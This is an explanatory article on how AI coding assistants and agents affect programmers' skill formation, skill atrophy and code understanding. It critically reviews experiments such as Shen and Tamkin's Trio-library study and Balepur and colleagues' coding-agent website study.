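# Skill formation and skill atrophy among programmers who use AI assistance

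## What a programmer's skill consists of and how it is measured

Programming means writing instructions that a computer can carry out and finding out why they go wrong. People have mostly learned it by writing programs, working out why they fail and trying again. AI systems now do much of this work for both students and professional engineers. This could affect skill formation, which means acquiring an ability that one can later use without help, and skill atrophy (or deskilling), the decline through disuse of an ability a person already had. Both matter outside the classroom because somebody still has to check what the AI produces. Automation can also deprive operators of the practice they need when it fails, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued about industrial plants in 1983.

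AI tools differ in how much work they leave to the programmer. Autocompletion suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. A chat assistant answers questions and offers code, which the programmer must then put into the program. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edits files and runs commands itself on the programmer's instruction. Programmers normally delegate to an agent, meaning that they have the AI do the task instead of doing it with the AI's help. But they can also delegate to a chat assistant by pasting in the whole assignment and copying out the answer, so interpreting a study requires knowing how participants used their tool as well as which tool they had.

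Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The share appears lower elsewhere. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), estimated that AI writes about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

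### The parts of the skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, take four kinds of test question from an earlier review of computer science assessments: code writing, code reading, debugging and conceptual questions. Working engineers would add design, the decision about how to divide a program into parts. A few lines of Python call on all five. This function is meant to return the average of the temperatures recorded so far:

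```python
def average_so_far(temperature, readings=[]):
    readings.append(temperature)
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

The first line names the function and its inputs, and provides an empty list in case the caller has no earlier readings. The next line adds the new temperature to the list, and the last divides the sum by the number of readings.

Code writing is producing these lines from the description, which includes remembering that `append` adds an item to a list. Code reading is working out what they do, often by tracing, or following the computer's steps by hand. For example, calling the function with 10 returns 10.0. Suppose a programmer then calls it with 20 for a second weather station, expecting 20.0, and gets 15.0. Debugging is finding the cause, which is that the 10 from the first station is still in the list. Conceptual knowledge is understanding why it is still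 there. Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, and every call that isn't given a list uses that one. Someone who doesn't know this can read all three lines and see nothing wrong. Design is deciding whether the function should store readings at all, or whether each station should keep its own list and pass it in.

Shen and Tamkin consider some of these abilities more important than others for checking AI-written code. A supervisor needs debugging skill to notice errors and work out their causes, code reading to verify the code before release, and conceptual understanding to judge whether it uses a library (a package of ready-made code) as its makers intended. They expect low-level code writing, such as remembering syntax, to matter less than design. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a quick search can fix a syntax error. That is reasonable,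 but it means the quiz doesn't measure whether participants could have written the code themselves.

The evidence is mixed on whether a person can keep the ability to read code while losing the ability to write it. According to research reviewed in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), practice at tracing code can improve students' code writing, even among students who already trace well. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a typical order in which students learn to trace code, then explain it, then write it. It also describes a strong correlation between explaining and writing, but a correlation doesn't show which ability contributes to the other, or whether a third factor contributes to both.

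Other experiments suggest that reading and writing code are more separate skills. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite a 1988 comparison by Kessler between people who practised working out the result of code in LISP, an old programming language, and people who practised writing code to produce a given result. Participants were much more fluent in the direction they had practised. Pennington and colleagues repeated the finding in 1995, though they saw some transfer to the unpractised direction. On this evidence, an engineer who only reviews code is practising reading, and only part of the benefit should carry over to writing. Learning to write code did not guarantee the ability to read it even before chat assistants were common. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) notes that many learners who have taken a programming course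 still struggle to trace or explain code.

### Why practice builds skill

The psychologist John Anderson and his group at Carnegie Mellon University spent years studying how people learn to program. In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) distinguish declarative knowledge, facts that a teacher can tell a learner, from procedural knowledge, rules that connect a goal to an action. One of their LISP rules is roughly that to get the second element of a list, you remove the first element and take the first element of what remains. They describe such rules as "skills that are only acquired by doing". In their theory, a learner forms a rule by using the facts to solve a problem, and each further use strengthens it.

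Their records of students at work fit this. Students got better at a rule the more they applied it, and forgot only a little between lessons. Typing the same symbol for a different purpose did not count as practice of the rule. However, Anderson and colleagues concluded from the 1997 experiments that people begin by analogy with examples they have studied and only gradually come to rely on rules. AI-written code could presumably serve as such an example, provided the learner then uses it to solve a problem.

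Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember words better when they produce them themselves. Some students read pairs of words on cards, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter f, and had to supply a synonym starting with that letter. On a later test, the students who had generated the words recognised more of them, a result known as the generation effect. In a further experiment, this advantage did not extend to the other word on the card, which everyone had only read. Word pairs are very different from software, but the result suggests caution about assuming that people will remember code just because they have seen it.

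If producing things oneself is slower, finishing quickly may conflict with learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this. It defines performance as what can be observed during practice or just after it, and learning as the relatively permanent change that shows up after a delay or on new problems. One can improve while the other gets worse. In one experiment, students practised calculating the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who finished all the problems of one kind before starting the next solved more during practice than those who were given the kinds in mixed order, but the mixed group did better a week later. British postal workers who practised typing in long daily sessions needed fewer days to reach a given standard than colleagues who spread their practice out, but they retained the skill less well.

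The nearest parallel to AI assistance in this review is a 1968 experiment on physical guidance. Participants learned to follow a target with a joystick, and some had another person guide their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided participants retained no more than people who had only watched. Programming isn't a motor skill, so we can't use the result to estimate how large the effect would be for code, but the likely reason for it carries over better. Help that prevents errors also spares the learner from retrieving the procedure from memory, and that retrieval is itself practice. Using a tool to avoid thinking one would otherwise have done is called cognitive offloading.

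Learners are poor judges of their own learning. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates said cramming was a more effective way to learn than spaced study. So a programmer's report that she learns a lot with an assistant is weak evidence that she does.

Help that speeds up the work can also improve learning. Anderson's group built a LISP tutor that followed the student's typing symbol by symbol, pointed out each mistake at once and supplied the next step to students who were floundering. In a short course in 1984, students with the tutor finished the exercises 30% faster and scored 43% higher on a test than students who did the same exercises without it. In a second evaluation, they were 64% faster and scored 30% higher. The researchers attributed the second difference in test scores to the students without the tutor, some of whom never reached a working solution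 to some exercises. The tutor reduced the time students spent stuck but left them to write most of the program. A modern assistant can do the same or write the whole program, and these two uses should have quite different effects on learning.

### Skill formation, skill atrophy and code understanding

Suppose an engineer can't say why the temperature function returned 15. She may never have learned how Python treats default values, which is a failure of skill formation. She may have known it five years ago and forgotten it through disuse, which is skill atrophy. Or she may know it well but never have looked at this function, because an agent wrote it last night. In that case she lacks code understanding, which means knowing what a particular program contains, what it does and what would happen if somebody changed it. She could gain that understanding by reading the code for an hour, but this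 would do little to fix the other two problems.

To study skill formation, researchers need people who lack a skill. They let some learn it with AI and others without, then test everyone without AI. Shen and Tamkin did this with programmers who had never used a particular Python library. A quiz on the same afternoon is informative, but experiments on delayed tests suggest that adding a second quiz some weeks later would be better.

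Measuring skill atrophy requires testing the same people before and after a period of working with AI, along with a comparison group that worked without AI over the same period. The comparison group is needed because people's skills change anyway and people do better on a test when they retake it. Comparing heavy AI users with non-users at a single point in time can't show atrophy, because the heavy users may never have had the skill.

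Even when a programmer's score drops between two tests, the skill may be lost or only temporarily hard to retrieve. Bjork (2009) separates a skill's storage strength, roughly how well a person has learned it, from its retrieval strength, how readily it comes to mind now. Older theorists made a similar distinction. They measured learning by how fast a person relearned the skill, and momentary readiness by how quickly and reliably the person responded. An engineer who struggles after a year of delegating work to AI may recover in a week or may have to start over. A single test at the end of the year would give the same score in both cases, so a good study of atrophy would also measure how long recovery takes.

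The natural way to measure code understanding is to ask people about their own program. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* proposes software that generates such questions from the code a student submits. For the function above, it might ask what `readings` contains when the second call begins. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had students complete three short programs, then answer ten open questions without access to their code, once immediately and again 48 hours later. Some questions were about details of the students' submitted solutions, and others were about general programming concepts. The total score therefore mixes code understanding with skill. It also depends on memory, because the students couldn't look at their code, as an engineer at work usually can.

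### Comparing people with and without AI

Assisted performance, how well someone does a task while the AI is available, measures the person and the tool together. The chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could write complete, correct code for both tasks, so a participant could submit perfect work without learning anything. Teachers have long treated a working program as evidence that its author understood it, and Bergh and Vassar point out that AI makes this evidence unreliable. Outside software engineering, Wiles and colleagues, whose work Shen and Tamkin summarise, gave AI to consultants without a technical background for data science tasks. They called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities did not persist once they lost access. Measuring what a person can do alone requires testing unassisted performance, with the tool removed.

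Studies also have to account for who chooses to use AI. Over a semester-long course, Poitras and colleagues observed that students with less coding proficiency were more likely to seek its help. A researcher who simply compared users with non-users would then find the users weaker even if the tool had no effect. Randomly assigning who gets the assistant should make the two groups about equal, on average, in prior ability, motivation and everything else. A later difference larger than chance would readily produce is then reasonable evidence of an effect. With a few dozen participants, the groups can still differ by chance, so careful studies also report how experienced each group was at the start.

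Researchers usually express the size of a difference as Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. If one group averages 70 points, the other averages 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 10/20, or 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. When scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. For comparison, *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, found an average d of 0.40 for generating material over reading it.

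Anderson and colleagues objected to this kind of measure because the standard deviation depends on the test's design and how varied the test-takers are. They called the resulting numbers "virtually meaningless except to establish the direction of the difference", and preferred to fix a level of mastery and compare how long each group takes to reach it. Their judgment seems too harsh, since d allows at least rough comparison between tests with different scales. But the objection has merit. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 20, perhaps because everyone recruited had similar experience, d for the same ten-point gap would double to 1.0, although nobody had learned any more or less. The raw scores are therefore useful too.

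## Developers learning an unfamiliar library with a chat assistant

Shen and Tamkin studied whether programmers still learn something new for their work when they use a chat assistant. In their experiment, published in January 2026, 52 Python programmers did two small tasks with an unfamiliar library, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without one. The programmers with the assistant scored clearly lower on the quiz and finished the tasks only slightly sooner. The research comes from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, though the assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, from its competitor OpenAI.

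### The library and the tasks

A simple program does one thing at a time. If it requests a customer's record from a server, it does nothing else until the record arrives. Asynchronous programming lets a program do other work while it waits, and engineers often learn it on the job. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming. Shen and Tamkin chose it because it is less well known than asyncio, an older Python library for the same purpose, and because it involves new ideas as well as fluency in Python. Trio's developers also designed it to be easy to use, which suits an experiment that gives people about half an hour to learn it.

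The first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A solution might look roughly like this:

```python
async def timer():
    for second in range(1, 4):
        await trio.sleep(1)
        print(second)

async def delayed_hello():
    await trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(timer)
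        nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello)
```

The word `async` marks a function that can pause, and `await` marks a place where it may pause and let other functions run. `main` opens what Trio calls a nursery, a block that runs several functions side by side and ends only when they have all finished. The program prints 1 and 2, then the greeting, then 3.

Two mistakes are easy to make here. A programmer who leaves out `await` before `trio.sleep(2.1)` will see the greeting immediately, along with a warning that a coroutine (roughly, a function call that Python has prepared but not run) was never awaited. If she writes `delayed_hello()` with brackets in the last line, Trio receives a coroutine instead of the function itself, and Python raises a TypeError. To fix either mistake, she has to work out the difference between a function and a coroutine, which was later covered in the quiz.

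The second task was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Since `start_soon` doesn't return a result, participants also had to work out where to collect the records. Both groups had starter code, short explanations of the concepts and access to web search.

### Recruitment and pilots

Shen and Tamkin recruited crowd workers and paid each a flat $150. They accepted people who said they had more than a year of Python experience, wrote Python at least weekly, had tried AI coding assistants at least a few times, and had never used Trio.

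Keeping the control group from using AI was difficult. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of the control group used AI by copying the instructions into it and pasting back the results. The second pilot, with 107 people, had more explicit warnings, but about 25% of the control group still used AI. Participants also used it on the quiz. The platform offered no screen recording, so the researchers moved to one that did. Similar online experiments without recordings deserve some caution, because control participants who secretly use AI make the groups harder to compare.

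Recordings of the 20 people in the third pilot showed some of them scrolling between quiz questions to find answers, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz over several pages. They also cut the tasks from five to two, because people with AI could finish more of the five in the time available and so would have encountered more of Trio's concepts.

In the fourth pilot, also with 20 people, the AI group finished much sooner (d = 1.11, p = 0.03) and did far worse on the quiz (d = 1.7, p = 0.003). But only 60% of the control group finished both tasks in 35 minutes, compared with 90% of the AI group, and several people in the control group struggled with ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text. The researchers added hints about the ordinary Python for the main study. Because small pilots tend to exaggerate effects, the researchers planned for a quiz effect half as large (d = 0.85).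 They registered their plan and the quiz's marking scheme in advance.

The researchers invited 58 people to the main study. Of the 53 who completed it, they disqualified one who had left four quiz questions blank, so each group had 26 people.

Few of the paper's 52 participants were new to programming. Twenty-nine had been coding for seven years or more, 19 for four to six years, and four for one to three years. These figures poorly fit the description "mostly junior" software engineers, which appears in both Anthropic's summary for general readers, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), and InfoQ (2026), a news site for developers. Some participants may well have held junior posts, since years of coding aren't years of employment and most participants were between 25 and 35. The control group had the higher average score at every level of experience.

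### Quiz scores and completion times

Everyone began with a ten-minute warm-up in ordinary Python, without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for the Trio tasks and 25 minutes for the quiz, which had 14 questions worth 27 points. One question covered what happens to a parent task when a child task raises an unhandled error, and another showed code that opened a nursery incorrectly.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If the assistant had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1% of experiments. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the control group would outscore about 77% of the AI group. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.2, a small effect, to 1.3, a very large one.

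Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, but the difference they give in points, 4.15 out of 27, is 15.4%. Anthropic gives the two averages as 67% and 50%, a gap of 17 percentage points, but its chart shows the control group at about 65%, which is consistent with the 15.4% figure. The note on the paper's revised version of 1 February 2026 lists only corrected typos in the table of participants and a corrected link.

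Both numbers are percentage points of the whole quiz. Anthropic's statement that the AI group "scored 17% lower" could also mean 17% below the control group's score, but that would put the AI group at about 56% instead of 50%. Relative to the control group's score, the drop was about a quarter. The relative loss of learning may have been larger, because 38 of the 52 participants had used asyncio before and could presumably have answered some of the questions before they saw Trio. Those marks don't reflect learning in the session, so the missing 15 percentage points are a bigger share of what the control group learned.

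Chance may have given the control group a small head start. Before the experiment, six of its members got full marks on a five-question test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how long people took on the warm-up, and the effect hardly changed (d = 0.725, p = 0.016), but the warm-up involved no asynchronous programming, so the adjustment may not have corrected for this difference. Still, the head start can't explain much of the effect. If each of the three extra people scored 20 percentage points higher because of what they already knew, the control group's average would rise by only about two points.

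The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). The real saving was probably somewhat larger, because four people in the control group ran out of time before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI finished. Some participants also lost much of the time they saved to writing queries. Several spent up to 11 minutes in total on them, and a single query could take six.

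In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it slowed the AI group down. Nine people in the group did this, and four more mixed typing with pasting. Goedecke calculates that without them the AI users were 25% faster. That is a reasonable guess at how fast a practised user would be, but it isn't a fair comparison with the control group, which still includes its slow workers. Retyping didn't seem to help people learn either, since Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between participants who retyped the code and those who pasted it.

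The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't registered this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but the recordings suggest an explanation. The median participant in the control group ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one. Of the 12 people who completed both tasks without errors, only two were in the control group. Errors specific to Trio, like the two described above, were also much more common in the control group. The researchers think the control group learned to debug by resolving these errors without help. That seems likely, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the control group also differed in other ways, such as spending more time writing code. Since the quiz covered the same concepts as the errors, it also can't show whether the AI users became any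 worse at debugging other kinds of program.

### Six patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and identified six patterns among the AI users, based on what they asked, how often they asked and how much time they spent coding.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
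| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then delegated all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
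| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The table includes 24 of the 26 people in the AI group. Four of them delegated all the work to the assistant, and 21 of the 25 whose recordings survived asked it to explain something at least once. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the gap would have been larger if everyone had asked only for code.

The table is weak evidence of how much a programmer would gain by using an assistant differently. Those who had it write the code averaged 39%, and those who also asked a few questions afterwards averaged 86%, but the second group was only two people. The overall results imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the average of two people has a standard error of about 15. The next two people to work this way might easily average 70%. Differences among the three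 high-scoring patterns, or among the three low-scoring ones, therefore mean very little.

Selection is a bigger problem, because nobody assigned the participants to a pattern. A programmer who already understands asynchronous code can ask a precise question about Trio and fix her own errors, while one who is lost is more likely to just paste in the error message. These two programmers might have scored differently on the quiz whatever the assistant did. Similarly, the four people in the progressive reliance pattern may have delegated the second task because they hadn't understood the first.

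Comparing the high-scoring patterns with the control group has the same flaw. The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average control participant, but this doesn't show that their use of AI did no harm, because the control group also includes people who would have delegated everything if they had been allowed an assistant. A fair comparison would match the seven with control participants of the same ability and temperament, who might have scored well above 65%. According to the paper's abstract, three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes", which is more than the data can support. Anthropic is more careful and says that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

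Testing whether the way people use AI affects what they learn requires telling them how to use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool, for example with instructions that made it withhold answers. In four of the six, steering people to work with the AI, instead of having it do the work, raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear benefit. So there is decent evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn, but it comes from these experiments and not from the six patterns.

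### Objections to the experiment

A quiz taken minutes after a task may be a poor measure of skill. In SICPers' *Opinionated Read*, a software engineer asks what would have happened after a day or a week, and whether quiz scores would predict success on a related task. Anthropic accepts that the experiment leaves this open. A delay could widen the gap, since the benefits of harder practice often show up late. It could also narrow the gap, since people who use Trio for half an hour and never again may soon forget nearly all of it, with or without AI, and those who go on to use it every day may catch up.

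Only four participants had one to three years of experience, two in each group. That is too few for the charts to support SICPers's further claim that AI made participants at that level much faster without reducing how much they learned. The post's complaint about replication is more justified, because the paper doesn't name the coding platform or give the assistant's full instructions, and either could affect how people used the assistant.

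Shen and Tamkin agree that an hour is short, since skill usually forms over months or years. They concede that participants had less reason to learn Trio than engineers who needed it for their jobs. Participants received the same pay whatever their quiz score. They knew a quiz was coming, but the instructions told them to complete the tasks as fast as they could and encouraged the AI group to use the assistant to do so. One AI user reported getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Another wanted to understand the library better but felt there wasn't time.

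Both groups were told to hurry, but the instruction probably affected them differently, because only the group with AI could save time by not writing the code themselves. The experiment therefore measures what people learn when they rush through a task with an assistant. Such rushing is common at work, so the result is relevant to employers who set tight deadlines. It doesn't show how much a motivated engineer could learn from the same assistant without time pressure.

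Goedecke is puzzled that the researchers used GPT-4o when better models were available, and wonders whether a stronger one would have caused users fewer problems. A stronger model might have saved them time, but there is less reason to think it would have taught them more, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks. Users who asked about Trio could get clearer explanations from a better model, but they would also have even less reason to ask.

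Experiments on arithmetic suggest that newer models don't remove the problem. In one from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people solved three easy fraction problems alone, then worked through 11 more. About half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for those 11, and everyone solved three final problems without it. The paper concludes that AI assistance makes people less persistent and worse at solving problems on their own. Fractions are much simpler than asynchronous programming, and most adults have met them before, so the experiment provides little evidence about anything except whether the problem persists with newer models.

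Programming with AI through a chat window is also becoming less typical. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because agents require even less from the user, and they describe their result as a lower bound. They didn't test agents, but a later experiment with students building a website compared agents with chatbots directly.

Goedecke's most interesting objection is that engineers using AI may make up for learning less from each task by completing more tasks. If an engineer with AI learns 75% as much from each task as a colleague without it, she learns just as much overall by completing a third more tasks in the same time, and she learns more if she completes more than that. She may also see more parts of the company's software. The experiment can't rule this out, because Shen and Tamkin cut the number of tasks to two so that faster participants wouldn't meet more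 concepts. That was the right choice for measuring how much people learn from a given task, but it excludes the benefit Goedecke describes.

The actual time saving gives Goedecke's argument little support. Cutting a task from 25 minutes to 23 would let an engineer complete only about 9% more tasks, far short of a third more. An agent could save much more time than this chat assistant did, but the engineer would probably also learn less from each task. Goedecke suspects there is no real substitute for working through code by hand. He adds that companies pay engineers to deliver software, not to learn, so engineers may have to set aside time for study, as doctors do.

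### Related experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same library and quiz. The most informative comparison is an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, which resembles it in several ways but had the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group was allowed to use AI and had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o open in front of them, and about 70% of them used AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the group that wasn't (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations).

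Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did, whereas Shen and Tamkin told programmers to be quick. Students with AI also spent as long on the assignment as those without it, and shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching. The subject matter may matter as much. The tests covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain, but much of programming relies on procedural knowledge. An explanation of coroutines is useful, but someone who has fixed the TypeError herself has also practised recognising it. Because the two experiments differ in so many ways, they can't show which explanation is right.

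Contractor and Reyes also read their students' chat logs and found a similar split. Students who used AI mainly for explanations kept some of their advantage a week later, while the 9% of users who had it write the essay did not. These students also chose their own approach, so the comparison has the same weakness as the six patterns.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studied code understanding rather than skill formation. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Because each person worked both with and without AI, differences in ability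 between people matter much less than in an experiment with two separate groups.

Participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves, and finished the search 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task had significantly worse comprehension. These results point in the same direction as Shen and Tamkin's, and in both studies people seem to have lost most when they left the thinking to the assistant. The average gap looks smaller here, perhaps because each program was a single method that participants could reread during the search. Shen and Tamkin's participants couldn't look back at their code during the quiz, and one in the control group complained about this.

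Oertel and colleagues also summarise two smaller experiments with less worrying results. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, to work on an existing program. They performed better with it but understood the program no better, though those who often checked the AI's work understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI, but had only 21 participants. If they were split into two groups, an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time.

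## Students building a website with a coding agent

Programmers are still responsible for code that an agent writes, and they often have to change it later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build the same game as a small website, half with a coding agent and half with a chatbot that left most of the coding to them. The agent users produced more accurate games in less time but understood their own code much less well. Both groups then extended their code about equally well. This experiment tested how well students understood their code, whereas Shen and Tamkin had tested whether programmers learned a new library.

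Earlier comparisons of agents with less autonomous tools mostly measured productivity. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students use both GitHub Copilot and the agent OpenHands. With the agent, task correctness was 35% higher on average and the work took about half the effort, but participants wanted to understand its output better. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared Copilot's question-answering and agent modes in a study of 24 developers. The agent mode cut completion time by 61.7% without significantly improving correctness, and developers shifted from active collaboration to passive supervision.

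### The game and the two assistants

The game, "zic-zac-zoe", is a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a whole row or column. The students had 50 minutes to complete three files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game's logic. Nobody told them that they would later answer questions about the code or extend it.

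Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The agent edited the student's files directly, summarised what it had done and let the student accept or reject the changes. The chatbot had no access to the student's code. It answered questions about syntax and gave generic snippets of at most five lines, but would not write the game.

Balepur and colleagues gave the comparison group this chatbot instead of no AI because participants told not to use AI often use it anyway, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots. But the chatbot was far more restrictive than Shen and Tamkin's assistant, so the experiment compares students who had an agent write the code with students who wrote it themselves with some help on syntax. It can't show how an agent compares with an ordinary chat assistant.

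The participants had been coding for 5.4 years on average, and most were graduate students. Before the task, the two groups scored similarly on a 12-question quiz about HTML, CSS and JavaScript.

### Questions about each student's own code

Because every student had a different program, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, helped write 12 questions about each student's code after submission. The students answered without access to their files, apart from snippets shown in the questions.

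Six questions tested recall. In three, students saw a list of names and picked out the functions, page elements or style rules that were in their code. In the other three, they saw two snippets that did the same job and had to recognise their own.

The other six tested reasoning. For three important snippets, students had to identify the snippet's purpose and then predict what would happen if somebody changed it. For example, a student's JavaScript might find the line of text that shows whose turn it is like this:

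```javascript
const statusElement = document.getElementById("status");
```

The question was what would happen if somebody changed only the element's ID in the HTML, from `status` to `game-status`. The JavaScript would look for an ID that no longer existed, so the line would never update.

The researchers wrote templates for the reasoning questions, and GPT-5.2 filled in the details and adjusted the answers. In one template, the correct answer was that a CSS rule applies to elements with a matching ID. For students who had attached their rule to `body`, which is a tag name, the model changed the correct answer to elements with a matching tag name. If a student hadn't attempted a feature, the model skipped the questions about it.

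Balepur and colleagues checked the questions fairly thoroughly. Two students who hadn't seen the code answered 12 recall questions and got 38% right, when guessing would average 50%, so the wording didn't give the answers away. The researchers also compared recall questions from the study with the submitted code and found that 94% to 100% were accurate, depending on the type of question and the group. In a sample of 40 reasoning questions, the marked answer was always correct.

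Even with these checks, the questions that asked students to recognise their own snippet may have been easier for the chatbot group. GPT-5.2 wrote the wrong alternative, with instructions to copy the style of the original. A chatbot user could often look for her own way of writing, while an agent user had to choose between two snippets written by AI.

### Accuracy and understanding

Balepur and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score each website against 15 criteria. On a sample of 20 websites, its scores agreed almost perfectly with those of one of the researchers. Agent users met more criteria and submitted sooner than the chatbot group. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group, probably because the agent users had completed more of the game.

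The chatbot group did much better on the questions about the code (d above 0.80, p < 0.002). Averaging the four types of question gives about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users, but the gap varied a great deal between types:

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that are in the code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognise one's own snippet | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
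| Identify a snippet's purpose | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict the effect of a change | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Agent users did little better than chance at recognising their own code, as the generation effect would predict. The overall gap therefore exaggerates the practical problem, because engineers rarely need to recognise code from memory at work. The gap in identifying a snippet's purpose is more worrying, because agent users failed at this more than a third of the time, even with the snippet in front of them.

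The two groups scored the same on predicting the effect of a change, which is perhaps closest to what a supervisor needs to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation isn't very convincing, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Agent users may still have been considerably worse, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 18 percentage points lower to 16 points higher than the other group.

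Students who did well on the initial quiz also understood their code better, whichever assistant they had. In the chatbot group, they built more accurate websites too. In the agent group, nearly everyone's website scored highly, so it was hard to tell much about a student from the finished site. Mentors in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with open-source software projects, have had the same problem. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 mentors and administrators, who found that working contributions had become weaker evidence of what newcomers understood. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply.

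### Extending the code without the agent

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Both groups now used the restricted chatbot. Only 16% of participants had expected to have to modify their code.

Agent users did slightly better at extending the code, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for the initial quiz. This difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.71), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

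Balepur and colleagues attribute the small difference to two opposing effects. Agent users started from better code, which was easier to extend, but they understood it less, which made extending it harder. In the researchers' statistical model, the better starting code added about 18 points and the lower comprehension subtracted about 20. About 6 more points came from neither effect, a figure indistinguishable from zero.

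Better starting code plausibly helped, because students needed a game in which players could place symbols before they could colour those symbols. Under the marking scheme, a website without working turns automatically failed all three criteria about colour, so students in the chatbot group with an unfinished game had to repair it first or lose those marks.

The estimated harm from lower comprehension is much less certain, because it comes from comparing students whose first websites were equally accurate, and which assistant a student had affected that accuracy. Suppose two students each met 14 of the 15 criteria. One used the agent, and nearly everyone who used it did well. The other wrote the game herself in under 50 minutes, which was much harder. The second student is probably the better programmer and would probably extend her code better even if using an agent had done no harm. Adjusting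 for initial quiz scores corrects for some of this difference in ability, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure all of it.

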